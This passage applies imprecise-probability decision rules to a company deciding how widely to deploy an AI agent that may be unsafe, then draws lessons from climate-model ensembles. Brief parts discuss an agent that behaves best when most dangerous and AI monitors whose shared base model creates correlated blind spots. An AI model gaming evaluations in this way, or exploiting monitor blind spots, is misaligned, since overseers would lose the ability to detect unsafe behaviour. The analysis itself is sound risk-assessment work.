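Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model begins with near-ignorance. As *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) explains, it allows any probability from 0 to 1 for the next outcome but limits how strongly each member holds its opinion. If the opinions have the strength of s earlier observations, then after k failures in n tasks the chance that the next task fails runs from

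k / (n + s) to (k + s) / (n + s)

With s = 2, the 100 tasks without a failure give a range of 0 to 2%, and 30 failures in 1,000 tasks give 3.0% to 3.2%. The engineers learned from the record even though they started with no view about the next task.

This solution depends on accurate records. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) examines what happens when the quantity of interest can be observed only indirectly. Suppose the logging software has a 1% chance of recording a failure as a success. If the agent always failed, a long run of recorded successes would be extremely improbable, but the set contains priors so close to certainty that the agent always fails that logging errors remain the more probable explanation. The upper probability of failure therefore returns to 1. Since no real log is perfect, the engineers need to limit directly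 how extreme the priors can be.

### Evidence of unknown quality

Dilation and inertia both get worse when the quality of the evidence is unknown. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) studies a reasoner who must answer a yes-or-no question, starts at even odds, and receives signals that are each right with a fixed but unknown probability between 1/2 (pure noise) and 1.

After one signal for "yes", updating every member of the set gives probabilities from 1/2 to 1. A reasoner who assumed the worst would treat all signals as noise and never learn. Che and colleagues instead choose the belief that minimises the largest expected squared gap from the belief of someone who knows the source's quality. After one signal, that belief is 3/4, halfway between 1/2, the right answer if the source is useless, and 1, the right answer if it is perfect.

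With more signals, the hardest source to handle is one that may be either useless or barely informative, with a quality that approaches pure noise as the sample grows. The rule therefore cannot guarantee full learning, even with unlimited data. But if the source has a fixed quality even slightly better than chance, the reasoner does eventually learn the truth, though more slowly than someone who knows that quality. To square a small error (from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, say), the reasoner needs about four times as much data, while someone who knows the source's quality needs about twice as much.

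This is a better response to doubtful evidence than ignoring it or trusting it completely, but it assumes that the source never systematically misleads. An agent that behaves best when it is most dangerous would break that assumption, and more caution about noisy signals would not correct for it.

### How wide to make the set

Replacing one prior with a set moves the arbitrary choice to the edges of the set. Critics ask why an exact ε of 0.1 is easier to justify than an exact prior, and whether the reasoner now needs a set of sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's practical answer is to use the simplest model that is adequate for the problem. A set is useful if the conclusion stays the same under any reasonable choice of its edges.

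Past errors are the best guide to ε. If one in ten of a company's earlier priors turned out to be badly wrong, 0.1 is a sensible start. The analyst also chooses which kinds of contamination to allow. Sivaganesan and Berger calculated ranges for contaminations with a single peak, which excludes priors that put a spike of probability far from the base prior's peak. This restriction is reasonable for measurement error, but it could exclude the separate, unexpected dangers that worry people about AI.

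The set should also widen when the data contradict it. *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (2016) shows that some common sets don't, and proposes a boat-shaped set that does. The engineer who expected a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and gave that estimate the weight of 1,000 earlier tasks, can get a similar effect by letting the weight range from 100 to 1,000 tasks. After one failure in 1,000 tasks, every prior in the set gives an estimate of 0.1%. After 30 failures, the estimates range from 1.55% to 2.7%, a warning that the prior and the data disagree.

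A larger set of priors is not always safer. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) proves that if a reasoner fixes only a finite number of features of the prior in a sufficiently rich problem, the posterior range can become almost as wide as possible. The paper suggests a trade-off between stability and learning, since a reasoner whose set is open to every possibility may be unable to learn from the data.

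The engineers can show how much their own choices matter by reporting several values of ε side by side.

| ε | Lower probability that the agent is unsafe | Upper, listed rates only | Upper, hidden failure allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.55 |

They can also report the value of ε at which their conclusion fails. The conclusion that the agent is more likely safe than unsafe holds for every prior in the set until ε reaches 0.33 if only the listed rates are possible, or 0.15 if hidden failure is also possible. A colleague who disagrees with the engineers' base prior can then consider whether there is more than a 15% chance that it is badly wrong.

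## Choosing an action when the probabilities are a set

Suppose the engineers allow for a 10% error in their base prior and for hidden failure, so the probability p that the agent is unsafe lies between 0.23 and 0.44, with a best estimate of 0.29. The company can deploy the agent to all its customers, deploy it to a few, or withhold it. Full deployment earns $10 million if the agent is safe and loses $12 million if it is unsafe. Limited deployment earns $5 million or loses $1 million, and withholding earns nothing.

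| Option | Expected value ($ million) | p = 0.23 | p = 0.29 | p = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 10 − 22p | 4.94 | 3.62 | 0.32 |
| Limited deployment | 5 − 6p | 3.62 | 3.26 | 2.36 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the single estimate of p = 0.29, full deployment is worth slightly more than limited deployment. But limited deployment is worth more once p exceeds 0.3125, which is well inside the range.

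### Worst cases and regret

Maximin chooses the option whose worst expected value over the set is highest. The worst values are 0.32, 2.36 and 0, so the company deploys to a few customers. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares this to a game against an opponent who picks the distribution that hurts the player most. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, applied a version of maximin to machine learning models that predict credal sets. It avoided catastrophic decisions with little loss in average performance.

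Maximin ignores the favourable end of the range, so it would still choose limited deployment if the range ran from 0.01 to 0.44.

Minimax regret takes both ends of the range into account. For each distribution, it compares an option's expected value with that of the best option available, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Full deployment falls short by up to 2.04 (at p = 0.44), limited deployment by up to 1.32 (at p = 0.23), and withholding by up to 4.94, so the company again chooses limited deployment. With only two options like these, the rule picks the one with the higher expected value at the midpoint of the range, here p = 0.335.

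Under minimax regret, the choice between two options can depend on which other options are available. Suppose someone proposes full deployment without monitoring, which would earn 16 if the agent is safe and lose 28 if it is unsafe. At p = 0.23 this is worth 5.88, which raises the largest regret of limited deployment to 2.26. The largest regret of ordinary full deployment stays at 2.04, so the company switches from limited to ordinary full deployment because of a proposal it would never accept. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that maximin avoids this because it scores each option separately.

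### Rules that only exclude options

Levi's rule, E-admissibility, allows an option if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. Full deployment is best at probabilities below 0.3125 and limited deployment is best above that, so the rule allows both. It excludes withholding, which is never best.

Walley's maximality excludes an option only if some single alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution. It gives the same answer here, but it can be more permissive than E-admissibility. Suppose the company could also deploy to half its customers, earning 7 if the agent is safe and losing 6 if it is unsafe. That option beats full deployment when p is above 1/3 and beats limited deployment when p is below 2/7, so maximality allows it. E-admissibility excludes it, because for every p in the range, full deployment, limited deployment or both are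 better.

A coin flip between full and limited deployment would beat the half deployment for every p in the range. Schervish and colleagues restate a theorem of Walley's that maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options if the set of probabilities is closed and every mixture of options, such as this coin flip, is also an option.

Maximin can choose an option that isn't best under any probability in the set. In Troffaes's example, a coin's chance of heads is between 28% and 70%, and one of six bets pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. Maximin picks that bet, although for every probability in the range some other bet has a higher expected value.

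The company may also be unsure of its payoffs. *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* (Weirich, 2021) extends the permissive approach to that case by allowing any act that is best under some pair of probabilities and utilities.

### A penalty for leaving the base model

Maximin treats every distribution in the set as equally worrying and ignores everything outside it. Hansen and Sargent describe a rule with no sharp edge. It considers every distribution q over the hypotheses, but adds a penalty that grows as q moves away from the base distribution π:

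V = minimum over q of [expected payoff under q + θ × KL(q, π)]

The company then chooses the option with the highest V. A larger θ penalizes departures from the base model more heavily, so the company uses a large θ if it trusts that model and a small one if it fears the model is wrong.

Apart from a factor of θ, finding this minimum is the problem that Bissiri and colleagues solved to derive Bayes' rule, with the payoff divided by θ in place of the loss. If U(h) is the payoff when hypothesis h is true, the worst distribution is therefore

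q*(h) = π(h) × exp[−U(h)/θ] / Z

where Z is the sum of π(h) × exp[−U(h)/θ] over all hypotheses. This shifts probability towards the hypotheses with low payoffs. Under q*, log[q*(h)/π(h)] equals −U(h)/θ − log Z. Putting that into the penalty cancels the expected payoff and leaves

V = −θ × log Z

For full deployment with θ = 10, Z is 0.71 × exp(−1) + 0.29 × exp(1.2), or 1.224, so V is −2.0.

| θ | Full deployment | Worst-case p for full deployment | Limited deployment |
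|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.0 | 0.79 | 2.9 |
| 34 | 2.0 | 0.44 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 0.29 | 3.3 |

The choice switches at a θ of about 130. The worst-case column helps in judging whether a given θ is reasonable. With θ = 10, the company would evaluate full deployment as if the agent were 79% likely to be unsafe, far above the range the engineers consider credible. With θ = 34, the worst-case probability matches the top of that range.

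Because θ is in the same units as the payoffs, it also has to be scaled to their size. If every payoff were ten times as large, a θ of 1,000 would have the same effect as a θ of 100 does here, and the company would choose limited deployment.

In 2005, Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed smooth ambiguity preferences, which put weights on the models. Suppose a manager thinks 0.23 is twice as likely as 0.44 to be the right value of p. The weighted average is 0.30, and at that value full deployment is worth 3.4 and limited deployment 3.2. Under smooth ambiguity, the manager passes each model's expected value u through a curve φ before averaging. The curve flattens as u rises, so losses under one model count for more than equal gains under another. With φ(u) = −exp(−u/5), converting the weighted average of φ(u) back into money gives 2.9 for full deployment and 3.2 for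 limited deployment. Hansen and Sargent note that their own formula is a special case with an exponential curve.

This rule separates dislike of ordinary risk from dislike of not knowing which model is right. Its drawback is that the manager needs exact weights for the models, and the set was meant to avoid such numbers.

### When the company distrusts every model

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of caution. The decision maker has a set of models and fears that none is correct, so they calculate V with each model as the base and use the lowest result. For the company, the lowest result comes from p = 0.44. With θ = 100, full deployment is worth −0.3, which is worse than withholding, and limited deployment is worth 2.3. As θ grows without limit, the rule becomes maximin, which therefore accounts for uncertainty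 about which model is right but not for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive this rule from axioms about two rankings. The mental ranking puts one option above another only if it does better under every model in the set once the penalty is included, so some pairs can be left unranked. The behavioural ranking must cover every pair because the company has to act, and it ranks the remaining pairs cautiously.

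The important axiom concerns the mental ranking. Ordinary expected utility requires independence, meaning that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses their order. Maximin requires this only when the third option is a sure payoff. To represent fear of misspecification, Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues weaken the requirement further, so that changing the sure payoff's share of the mixture may reverse the order but changing its size may not. For example, with a base estimate of 0.29 and θ = 100, the company prefers limited deployment, but it would prefer full deployment if it held only a tenth of the project. This reversal is reasonable if a possible flaw in the model matters more when more money depends on it.

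The penalty cannot guard against an outcome missing from every model, whatever the value of θ, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives probability to something the model rules out. The company still needs a catch-all or a deliberate search for missing harms.

### Stress-testing a policy

Planners often have no agreed base model. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed robust decision making in the early 2000s, a method that starts from a proposed policy instead. Analysts simulate the policy in hundreds or thousands of scenarios, look for conditions shared by the scenarios in which it fails, and revise it to cope with them. They usually consider how likely those conditions are only after identifying them. Water agencies in the western United States have used the method to plan for drought.

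The company could vary p from 0.1 to 0.6 and the loss from fully deploying an unsafe agent from $6 million to $30 million, with the loss from limited deployment changing in proportion. If L is the loss from full deployment in millions, full deployment loses money on average when

p > 10 / (10 + L)

With the original loss of $12 million, the threshold is 0.45. With a loss of $24 million, it falls to 0.29, so the company's best estimate leaves it no safety margin. Limited deployment has a positive expected value in every scenario. Refining p alone would not have shown the analysts that the size of the loss deserves as much study as the probability.

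They would then add triggers for revising the plan. Suppose a safe agent fails one real task in 1,000, an unsafe one fails at least one in 100, and failures are independent. The company starts with limited deployment and monitors every task.

- After 61 tasks without a failure, even the upper probability that the agent is unsafe has fallen below 0.3125. Full deployment is now the better choice throughout the range, so the company expands.
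- If the first task fails, the odds that the agent is unsafe rise at least tenfold. The upper probability reaches at least 0.89, at which even limited deployment loses money on average, so a cautious company withdraws the agent.

Because of the library fault, the 61 tasks should come from many separate sessions. Stress tests explore only the quantities analysts chose to vary. Their advantage over a one-off choice is that the company decides in advance what evidence would change its mind, and limited deployment produces that evidence.

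### A profit that nobody should refuse

Some philosophers think that none of these rules should be needed, because a rational person would have a single probability. Elga (2010) argues for this in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* with two bets. Suppose someone's probability of rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The person knows that they will be offered both bets, one right after the other, and cares only about money.

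Accepting both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so it is foolish to refuse both. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one, since A is worth taking below 60% and B above 40%. But E-admissibility and maximality allow the person to refuse each bet when it is offered. Maximin requires refusing both if the person judges the bets separately, because their worst expected values are −$5 and −$7.50.

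The company's narrower range has the same weakness. An insurer could offer a contract that pays the company $7 million if the agent is safe and costs it $13 million if the agent is unsafe. The insurer could then offer a second contract that costs $6 million if the agent is safe and pays $14 million if it is unsafe. Together the contracts guarantee a gain of $1 million, but a company using maximin would reject each one.

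This is a missed gain, not a sure loss. Schervish and colleagues prove that someone who follows maximin, maximality or E-admissibility will never accept a series of individually attractive bets that together guarantee a loss.

The natural reply is to judge whole plans. Accepting both bets beats refusing both whether or not it rains, so every rule in this section excludes the plan of refusing both. A maximin chooser who looks ahead would accept A, knowing that accepting B as well guarantees a $5 gain. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) also argues that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud, 2013) finds an acceptable rule that handles Elga's case, but constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to resolve.

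Elga anticipated rules for plans and sequences of bets, and he argues against them. If Sally has refused bet A and is now considering bet B, she faces the same payoffs as someone with the same beliefs who was never offered A. Both care only about money, so Elga sees no reason why Sally alone should have to accept B. He also rejects the idea that refusing A should narrow Sally's probabilities to the values that justify the refusal, because by the same reasoning putting on a raincoat should make her more confident of rain.

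Elga's argument is strong against someone who judges each offer afresh, but weaker against a company, which can consider both contracts at one meeting or bind its managers to a written policy. Neither helps with an offer that nobody foresaw. Sharp probabilities don't fully protect an organisation either. If a manager who puts rain at 70% decides whether to accept A, and a colleague who puts it at 20% decides whether to accept B, the company will refuse both. Elga allows that two people with the same evidence could rationally hold different probabilities.

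### Changing plans after new evidence

Another complaint is that some rules make people abandon good plans. In the earlier example of the diagnostic script with the lost manual, seeing the light changes the probability of a fault from exactly 0.5 to a range from 0 to 1, whichever colour appears. If using the machine earns 3 when it is healthy and loses 1 when it is faulty, the expected value before the test is 1, so the company plans to use the machine whatever the light shows. After either colour, the worst expected value is −1, so a company that follows maximin would refuse to use the machine, and it would pay beforehand to avoid seeing the light.

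The table applies each rule to Elga's bets one at a time, and then to the machine after the light has come on. The base probability for the penalty rule is one half in both cases.

| Rule | Elga's bets | The machine | Does it settle the deployment choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Refuses both | Refuses to use it | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Accepts both | Uses it | Yes |
| E-admissibility, maximality | Allow refusing both | Allow either choice | No |
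| Penalty rule, θ = 10 | Refuses both | Uses it | Yes |

Minimax regret does well here, but only because it acts on the midpoint of the range when there are two options. Elga also objects to using the midpoint. Under that rule, someone whose range for rain is 10% to 80% must pay up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. Evidence too vague to justify a probability of exactly 45% can hardly justify a price limit of exactly $45.

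### Whether there is always a best guess

E-admissibility and maximality do better than maximin here because they never require the foolish choice, but they may rule out too few options. Critics add that the company must still act, and that any action it takes will reveal a best guess about the probabilities.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, denies that a person's choice reveals a single probability. His example is someone who cannot tell whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. A pause might give safety researchers more time, or it might restrain only the careful developers. Being undecided in this way is different from believing the odds are even. If this person considered the two effects equally likely, any new evidence favouring one would make it seem more likely than the other. But if an open letter in favour of a pause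 grew from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, someone who had no idea before would probably still have no idea.

The company's numbers support DiGiovanni on this point. The engineers' base prior gives a best guess of 0.29, which favours full deployment, while the midpoint of their range gives 0.335, which favours limited deployment. Both are natural choices, and the test record gives no reason to prefer either.

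Good forecasters beat chance with exact probabilities on questions about world politics, which suggests that precise guesses contain information. DiGiovanni accepts this but doubts that the skill carries over to the distant effects of today's actions, where nobody has a track record. This evidence supports narrow ranges on familiar questions more strongly than it supports a single number on every question.

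Paralysis is most serious for people who want to judge actions by all their consequences, including those in the far future. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has argued that such people, if they follow maximality, cannot even rank a charity that distributes malaria nets above one that grants wishes to sick children. DiGiovanni proposes ruling out options by their expected consequences as far as the evidence permits, then choosing among the rest on other grounds, such as duties or fairness.

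Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report on a competition for critiques of this kind of indecision, which drew 76 essays. The winner, Elliott Thornley, used the coin-flip argument from the half-deployment case. If an option is not best under any distribution in the set, some random mixture of other options is better, so a person with imprecise beliefs can rule out more options than maximality does.

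One of the judges replied in *Results* that being best under a single distribution is very weak support for an option, because the same option may be terrible under another. Another problem with randomising is that the company prefers the coin flip to half deployment for every p in the range, but once the coin has landed, there is at least one p for which it does not prefer the result to half deployment.

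In another prize-winning essay, Magnus Vinding objected that maximality lets one extreme distribution overrule all the others. This can easily happen in the deployment case, where maximality requires full deployment only if the upper probability is below 0.3125 and otherwise leaves the choice open. With hidden failure allowed, the upper probability passes that threshold as soon as the engineers admit a 1.5% error in their prior.

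Vinding suggested grading preferences by strength instead, for example by taking the range of expected values for each of two options and dividing the gap between the midpoints by the sum of the half-widths. By this measure, limited deployment has an advantage of 0.12, which is a weak preference. The judges doubted that a real person's set of probabilities has clear enough edges for such a calculation. The company's set does have explicit edges, but when the preference is this weak, other reasons can still strongly affect the choice. Limited deployment is easier to reverse, and the monitored tasks would help to show whether the agent is safe enough for the rest of the customers.

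## What climate projections teach about shared errors

Unlike the engineers, who could choose the bounds of their credal set, climate scientists take theirs largely from an ensemble, a collection of models whose forecasts they compare or combine. The main ensemble comes from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), to which institutes around the world contribute simulations. For decades, scientists treated the spread across these models as a rough measure of uncertainty.

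### Why agreement overstates certainty

Suppose each model predicts the warming by 2100 with an error that has two parts:

error of model i = c + eᵢ

The first part, c, is common to all the models, and eᵢ belongs to model i alone. If c has a standard deviation of τ and each eᵢ has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n models has an error variance of

τ² + σ²/n

With 24 models and both standard deviations at 0.5°C, the typical error of the average is about 0.51°C. An analyst who assumed the models were independent would calculate 0.10°C. The analyst could not detect the mistake from the ensemble, because c moves every forecast by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged.

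Climate models can share errors when they share components or methods. *ClimateSet* (2023), a dataset for training machine learning systems, notes that the Australian model ACCESS-CM2 uses the same atmospheric component as Britain's HadGEM3. The number of runs per model ranges from 1 to 97, so counting every run equally would give a few models most of the influence. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (2009) concludes that the spread of an earlier ensemble most likely understated the real uncertainty, because modelling groups had shared methods and results for years.

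Analysts can reduce the double counting by counting each family of related models once. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) keeps only models that seem unrelated and adds a term for the unknown discrepancy between the ensemble and the real climate. Stacking also reduces the effect of duplicates, but no choice of weights removes an error common to every model. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) points out that even a new generation of models is an imperfect test of the last one, because institutes reuse much of their code.

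### Britain's probabilities for 2080

In 2009 a UK government programme published UKCP09, a set of climate probabilities for the 21st century on a 25-kilometre grid. For central London in 2080, under medium emissions, it gave a 50% chance that summer rainfall would be 20% to 30% lower.

*The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models* (Frigg, Smith and Stainforth, 2013) explains how the scientists got such figures. They chose 31 important parameters of one climate model and ran a simplified version 280 times with different values. They used a statistical emulator to estimate the results for untried values. They then gave more weight to parameter values whose results matched past observations, and used a regional model to add local detail.

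Changing the parameters cannot correct an error in the equations, so the team added a discrepancy term, d:

true climate = model output at the best parameter values + d

They estimated the distribution of d from the differences between their model and 12 others. Frigg and colleagues object that other models are a poor substitute for the real climate. In the notation above, c cancels when one model is subtracted from another, leaving e₁ − e₂, so the 12 comparisons give no information about the common error. They mainly fear that the published distributions are centered on the wrong values, which is worse than being too narrow. They add that in nonlinear models, even a small error in the equations can grow large over decades.

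The UKCP09 team had conceded part of this in their documentation, where they called the estimated discrepancy a likely lower bound because some errors are common to all models. In 2016, the philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied that the broader argument about nonlinear models depends on an analogy with simple mathematical systems, and that many climate projections differ from those systems in relevant ways. Their reply weakens the general case against climate modelling, but it doesn't restore the information lost when c cancels. That loss matters most for local forecasts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had expressed confidence in such models at continental scales and above, which are far larger than one 25-kilometre square.

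### The models that ran too hot

Climate scientists could no longer justify counting all models equally once CMIP's sixth generation appeared, before the IPCC's sixth assessment of 2021. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), 18% of the new models had a climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) above 5°C, and 27% exceeded the highest value in the previous generation. Other studies suggested that the hottest models reproduced historical temperatures poorly, and the ones tested on the last ice age had trouble reproducing it too.

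Meanwhile, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, estimated sensitivity without simply adopting the models' values. They combined three kinds of evidence: studies of individual processes such as cloud changes, the warming since the 19th century, and ancient climates. If these are independent once the sensitivity S is known, Bayes' rule gives

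P(S | all evidence) ∝ P(S) × L_process × L_history × L_ancient

where each L is the likelihood of one kind of evidence. A sensitivity below 2°C was difficult to reconcile with any of the three. The strongest evidence against values above 4.5°C was how much the Earth cooled in the last ice age.

Shared errors can weaken this method too. Averaging three equally precise, independent estimates gives a standard error 58% as large as that of a single estimate. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 82% as large. Sherwood and colleagues used climate models to help interpret all three kinds of evidence, and warned that mistakes in doing this could reinforce one another. They therefore repeated the calculation with other priors and with allowances for errors that are hard to quantify. Their original 66% range was 2.6 to 3.9°C, and it stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C when they made these changes.

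| Assessment | Sensitivity | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| US National Research Council, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | None |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | At least 66% |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6 to 3.9°C | 66% |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4°C | At least 66% |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2 to 5°C | At least 90% |

The IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity in 2021 was 3°C. It based its main temperature projections on an emulator tuned to the new sensitivity range and three studies that weighted models by how well they matched observed warming. Carbon Brief reports that using this method instead of a simple average of the models lowered the projected temperature in 2100 by 0.2 to 0.7°C, depending on emissions.

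The article suggests that other researchers use only models with a transient climate response between 1.4 and 2.2°C. This response is the warming at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. The shortcut gives nearly the same global projections as the IPCC's method, but discards 40% of the models. The article recommends keeping the hot models for studying unlikely but severe outcomes. It also recommends studying the effects of a given amount of warming, whenever it occurs, because researchers can then use hot and cool models together.

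Two papers disagree about how much the hot models should count. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) includes the record temperatures of 2023 and 2024. It estimates a transient response of 1.81°C, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33°C, close to the IPCC's 1.2 to 2.4°C. *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 1.9 to 2.6°C, which excludes Boardman's central estimate. Gyuleva and colleagues argue that natural variability had held down recent warming. They also use satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the planet, which agree better with the hotter models.

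Both papers rely on a pattern across models, that those with more past warming also project more future warming. Gyuleva and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if all the models share a bias in the past trend. They may well share one, because they simulate a Pacific warming pattern that resembles El Niño, while the real pattern has looked more like La Niña. Until scientists know whether chance or a common flaw explains the mismatch, excluding the hot models is risky. For example, the 2.2°C cutoff excludes HadGEM3, whose transient response of 2.55°C falls within the newer range.

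### Sea level and the ice sheets

Sea level is harder to project because of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet. Most of it rests on ground below sea level, and it could break up through processes that models represent poorly.

Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, trace how the IPCC has handled the possibility of rapid ice loss. In its first three reports, the panel judged such loss unlikely and left it out of its projection tables. In 2007, after observations that existing models could not explain, it declined to give a likely range for sea-level rise. In 2013 it gave one, but cautioned that a partial ice-sheet collapse might add several tenths of a metre.

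Many readers misunderstood the range. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that used the 2013 figures and had no help from an IPCC author. Four interpreted the range as having a 90% probability, and none used the intended probability of about 66%. Only one cited the caveat as a reason to consider a larger rise.

The 2021 report uses probability boxes to summarise several complete probability distributions, each with a different treatment of the ice sheets. For every height x, a probability box gives the smallest and largest probability that any of the distributions assigns to a rise of at most x, which makes it a simple way to show a credal set. The report's range runs from the lowest 17th percentile to the highest 83rd percentile across the distributions, so every distribution gives that range a probability of at least 66%.

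| Confidence | Ice-sheet evidence | Rise by 2100 with very high emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Two projects that each combine many ice-sheet models | 0.63 to 1.01 m |
| Low | The same, plus a model with collapsing ice cliffs and a survey of expert judgement | 0.63 to 1.60 m |

The IPCC used the top of the low-confidence range for a storyline that describes how such an outcome could occur. In the storyline, strong warming destroys floating ice shelves early, instability spreads abruptly around Antarctica, and Greenland loses ice faster than projected. The report's summary for policymakers shows this outcome as a dashed curve beside the ordinary projections, where planners are less likely to miss it than if it were a caveat in the text.

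Keeping the two kinds of projection separate is especially useful for the distant future. Under very high emissions, the ice-cliff model gives a sea-level rise of 9.5 to 16.2 metres by 2300, and the other methods give 1.7 to 6.3 metres. Averaging the midpoints gives about 8.4 metres, which is outside both ranges.

The IPCC's label for the storyline, "low-likelihood, high-impact", is less helpful because the IPCC defines it to include outcomes whose probability is not well known. A planner could easily repeat the mistake of the first three reports and treat an unknown probability as a small one. A probability box also covers disagreement only among the distributions it includes. Adding two more sources widened the range above by 0.59 metres.

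### Asking experts for ranges

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, collected sets of probabilities directly from experts. (Kriegler also devised the open version of Bayes' rule described earlier.) In 2005 and 2006, 52 scientists completed an interactive questionnaire, and 43 of them gave probabilities for five events: collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, melting of the Greenland ice sheet, disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest and a shift towards lasting El Niño conditions.

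The experts gave a lower and an upper probability that warming would trigger the event under each of three warming paths to 2200. An expert with little evidence could therefore express concern with a high upper probability and doubt with a lower probability of zero. The lower probability was zero in 71% of cases for low warming, 33% for medium warming and 10% for high warming. A third of all the ranges were at least 0.5 wide.

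The chance of at least one event depends on how the five are related. With a probability of 0.2 for each event, that chance would be 0.67 if they were independent, 0.2 if they always happened together and 1 if no two could happen together. Kriegler and colleagues asked how each event would change the probability of the others, and used the answers to calculate bounds.

| Warming above the 2000 level | Lower probability of at least one event, experts weighted equally | Lower probability, weights allowed to vary widely |
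|---|---|---|
| Below 2°C | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 to 4°C | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Above 4°C | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The upper probabilities were close to 1 in almost every case, so only the lower ones were informative. Even the cautious figures in the last column far exceed the chances of catastrophe that economists were using for substantial warming. William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, for example, had put the chance of losing a quarter of world output at 6.8% for 6°C of warming. The comparison is loose because nobody knew how much each event would cost. The volunteers may also have been more worried than their colleagues.

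### When the tail dominates the expected cost

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about the structure of the climate system could make extreme outcomes dominate the expected cost of warming. His argument starts with the difficulty of estimating how widely outcomes vary. Suppose an analyst estimates the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution from ten observations. If both estimates were exact, the next value would have about a 1 in a billion chance of being at least six standard deviations above the mean. With a standard uninformative prior, accounting for errors in the estimates raises that chance to about 1 in 7,000.

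Whether the expected loss is finite depends on how fast the probability of a loss falls as its size grows. If each doubling of the loss makes it a quarter as probable, each step adds half as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total is finite. If each doubling makes it only half as probable, every step adds the same amount and the total has no limit. Weitzman also assumed that the value of a little extra consumption rises without limit as people approach having nothing. With a thick enough tail, the expected value of securing that little extra for the future is then infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. Capping the worst possible loss makes this value finite, but it then depends heavily on the cap, which the data cannot determine.

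Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only under restrictive assumptions about the tail and people's preferences. A society with those preferences would pay almost anything to avoid even a tiny chance of ruin from any cause, and no society behaves that way. He also argued that people can learn and cut emissions before the worst happens, so a catastrophe would require severe warming, severe damage and a failure to respond.

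Nordhaus is right that the infinite cost comes largely from the assumed preferences. But Weitzman's warning about the tail doesn't depend on it, because extreme outcomes can also make up most of a finite cost, and estimates of them are the least reliable. In the tests by Sherwood and colleagues, the top of the 66% range for climate sensitivity rose by up to 0.6°C, and the top of the 90% range by up to 1°C.

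### Which practices transfer to AI

Climate science's methods of presentation are the easiest to apply to AI forecasting. Forecasters can put a low-confidence storyline in the same table as their ordinary range and explain how it could happen. They can also assess risks at a given level of AI capability instead of a given date, as climate scientists do with levels of warming, so that people who disagree about timing can still compare their views of the risks. Surveys can ask experts for lower and upper probabilities so that respondents with no firm view don't have to invent a precise number.

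Checking for common origins is just as important for AI. Suppose the company uses ten AI monitors, each of which misses 10% of hidden failures. If the misses were independent, all ten monitors would miss only one failure in ten billion. But if the monitors share a base model, and the same blind spot causes half of each one's misses, all ten will miss at least one failure in 20.

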